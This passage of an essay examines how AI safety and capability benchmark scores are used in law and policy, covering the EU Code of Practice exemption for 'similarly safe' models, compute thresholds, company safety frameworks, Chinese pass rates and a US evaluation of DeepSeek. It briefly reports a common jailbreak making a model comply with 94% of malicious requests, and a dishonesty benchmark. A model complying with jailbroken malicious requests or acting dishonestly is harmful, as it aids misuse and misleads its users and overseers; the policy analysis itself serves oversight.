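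Vanschoren admits the safety tests are less mature than the capability tests. Work on measuring manipulation and loss of control is at an early stage, and developers use different methods. He still thinks existing tests can find problems. On AILuminate, which checks how models respond to requests for dangerous or illegal content, many models fail more than 10% of the time.

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the JRC but wrote their review in their own names, cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. If a safety score mostly rises with capability, a stronger model will look safer even if nobody has made it less dangerous. Vanschoren's second set of tests would then add much less information than it seems to.

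### An exemption for similar models

Benchmark scores have a more immediate legal use in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the safety commitments for models with systemic risk. Developers who sign must have qualified outside evaluators test these models. They can skip this step if they can't find any after a reasonable effort, or if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

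A model is judged "similarly safe" by comparison with an earlier model that has already been shown to comply with the Code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this judgment depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. "Similarly safe" status can also exempt a developer from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, has a section for such models.

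Suppose a developer compares a new model with a reference model on a 200-question test of dangerous biological knowledge. The reference model's true rate is 60%, and the developer treats a measured rise of up to 3 points as comparable. If the results of the two models have a correlation of 0.5, the chances of meeting that standard are:

| True rate of the new model | Chance of looking comparable on one test | Chance of looking comparable on all three tests |
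|---|---|---|
| 60%, the same as the reference | 81% | 53% |
| 66%, clearly more capable | 19% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes three such tests with independent errors. With one test, nearly a fifth of the more capable models would wrongly qualify for the exemption. Requiring a model to pass all three almost eliminates that mistake, but about half of the models that are no more capable would then fail to qualify. This seems acceptable, since a model that fails only has to go through the ordinary evaluation.

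Saturation is more dangerous in a comparison test than in a rule-out test, where it only means the company can't use the result as reassurance. On a saturated comparison test, nearly every new model scores about the same as the old one and so looks similarly safe. If both models get 97%, the new one may be far more capable in ways the test can't detect. A developer using this exemption should therefore have to show that the test could have detected an increase in capability.

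Small increases could also add up if each exempted model became the reference for the next. Five releases, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, would raise the score by 15 points without an outside evaluation. Requiring every reference model to have had the full evaluation would prevent this.

### Why legislators chose computation

California and New York also use training computation to decide which models their laws cover. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and later amendments made it similar to California's.

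| Law | Compute threshold | Effect of exceeding it | Can the developer escape by showing low capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The law presumes high-impact capabilities | Yes, if the Commission accepts its arguments |
| California | 10^26 operations | The model is a "frontier model", with the most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York, as amended | 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California | No |

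The example model with 400 billion parameters would be over the EU's threshold but well under the two states' thresholds. The EU treats computation as evidence of capability, which a developer can counter with other evidence. In the two states, computation is part of the definition of the models the law covers, so a developer can't exempt its model by showing that it scores badly on benchmarks.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for this approach. They consider training compute the most suitable measure so far for identifying models that need regulatory scrutiny, because it is quantifiable and correlates with capabilities and risks. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

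Computation is still only a rough proxy, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers and get much of the larger one's ability with far less computation. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to trigger further scrutiny, such as evaluations, and not to determine which safeguards a model needs. Used this way, the threshold reduces the number of models that need testing.

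### When a company's own test becomes binding

California law lets developers choose those tests. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set these thresholds, but a company that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law will also require published frameworks.

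A benchmark score can therefore acquire legal force when a company writes it into its framework. If a framework promises not to release a model with a dishonesty rate of 50% or more on MASK, as xAI's once did, releasing a model with a rate of 55% could break the law, and the state would not have to show that the test measured anything important.

A framework that relies on judgement is much harder to enforce than one with numerical limits. If a company promises only to consider all the evidence, the state can punish it for not doing so or for misleading the public about it, but can't point to a number the company ignored. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. xAI dropped its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after the law took effect, although there is no evidence that legal risk was the reason.

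A developer can also change its framework, though the California law requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The developer can therefore retire a flawed test much more easily than if the legislature had named that test in the law. It can also drop a sound test that has become inconvenient, as long as it is willing to justify the change publicly.

### China's pass rates

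China regulates test scores more directly. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, issued by the country's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, requires providers to build banks of test questions and reach minimum pass rates on samples drawn from them. A national standard with similar requirements followed in 2025. Providers use the results in the security assessment they submit when they register a public service, so a low score can delay a launch.

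The standard has separate question banks for requests that a service should refuse and for questions that it should answer. If it measured only refusals, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. xAI's old limit on answering dangerous biology questions did not include a test of questions that the model should answer.

With a fixed pass rate, a service that falls short can still pass by luck. Suppose a service must give acceptable answers to 90% of 1,000 questions drawn by its provider. A service that would give acceptable answers to 89% of all such questions has about a 16% chance of passing. If the provider can draw three samples and submit the best one, the chance rises to about 40%. Private testing gives the same advantage on a leaderboard. A regulator could remove this advantage by drawing the sample itself or by requiring providers to report every attempt.

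Providers write their own question banks, so two services that both score 93% may have been tested on questions of quite different difficulty. The questions must cover required types of risk, but a provider can still choose easy examples of each. An advantage is that there is no single public test for every developer to train on. The scores can show that a provider completed the required procedure, but they are a poor basis for comparing services.

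The standard also measures something different from the dangers in OpenAI's framework. Many of the questions test whether a service follows Chinese rules on content, including political content. A high pass rate is evidence that the service usually follows those rules, but it is little evidence of whether the model could help an expert carry out a cyberattack.

### Decisions that depend on scores and statements that cite them

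South Korea uses benchmark scores to help decide which companies get public support. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to receive help, such as access to computing power, to develop national AI models. It planned to eliminate teams in later rounds. The evaluation combines benchmark results with judgements by experts and users.

How much a score matters in such a competition depends on its weight and on how close the teams are. If benchmarks count for 40 of 100 points, a lead of 5 percentage points on them adds 2 points to the total. A slightly lower mark from the experts could cancel that out. But if two teams are within 2 points of each other at the elimination line, the same lead could decide which of them keeps its funding.

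The competition also creates the kind of steep reward that Chen and colleagues assume in their model of leaderboards. The lowest-ranked team to survive a round keeps its support and the team just below it loses its support, so both have a strong reason to prepare for the benchmarks. The experts and users weaken that reason if they judge qualities that such preparation doesn't improve.

In a September 2025 evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found the DeepSeek models behind in performance, cost and security. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

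Sampling error can't explain a gap that large. But CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, so it has a conflict of interest, as Cohere did in its audit of Chatbot Arena. Independent researchers can run DeepSeek's openly available models and repeat the parts of the evaluation that use public benchmarks, but not the tests that CAISI keeps private.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, but it did not ban any model or set a threshold. Several government bodies, including the state of Texas, had already banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, mainly over security and data concerns. The scores can't have been the reason for those bans, though they gave officials another argument for keeping them.

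Asking what would have happened if the scores had been different helps distinguish a decision based on scores from a statement that only cites them. A Chinese provider below the pass rate would have to change its service or test it again. A South Korean team near the elimination line might lose its funding. If DeepSeek's models had scored better, Lutnick would have had a weaker argument, but there is no sign that any rule would have changed. The distinction matters when judging the harm a flawed benchmark does, because an error in a score that officials merely quote misleads the public but does not directly deprive a company of a licence or funding.

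### What happened when US rules named credit ratings

US financial regulators had a similar problem with a privately produced score. From the 1970s, they wrote credit ratings into their rules, for example by letting securities firms hold less capital against highly rated bonds. After the rating failures of the 2008 financial crisis, Congress decided that the rules relied too much on the rating agencies.

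Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, ordered federal agencies to review their rules within a year and replace references to credit ratings with other standards of creditworthiness. The replacement took much longer, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was still working on it in 2023. Each rule needed a substitute that firms could apply, and writing one was often harder than agreeing that the ratings were flawed.

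A law that names a benchmark could face the same delay. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro with a single announcement, five months after making it. If a regulation had named that benchmark, companies would have had to keep using it until the regulator chose a replacement and completed the legal procedure. The EU's power to amend its benchmarks by delegated act and the official list of retired benchmarks that San Joaquin and colleagues propose would both help. A simpler solution would be for the law to describe the ability to be tested and leave the choice of test to a document that officials can revise quickly.

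Removing a score from the rules doesn't stop people from using it. Investors still consult credit ratings, and private contracts still refer to them. Buyers and journalists could likewise keep citing a benchmark after regulators drop it, for the same reasons they cite benchmarks that no law mentions.

Tests of dangerous capabilities differ from credit ratings in two ways. A bond issuer wants a high rating, whereas a developer facing a capability threshold may want a low score. Regulators can also check credit ratings against later defaults, but they have no similar record for tests of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and won't get one if safeguards work. A regulator could therefore rely on a bad capability test for longer than on a bad credit rating, because fewer events would expose the mistake.
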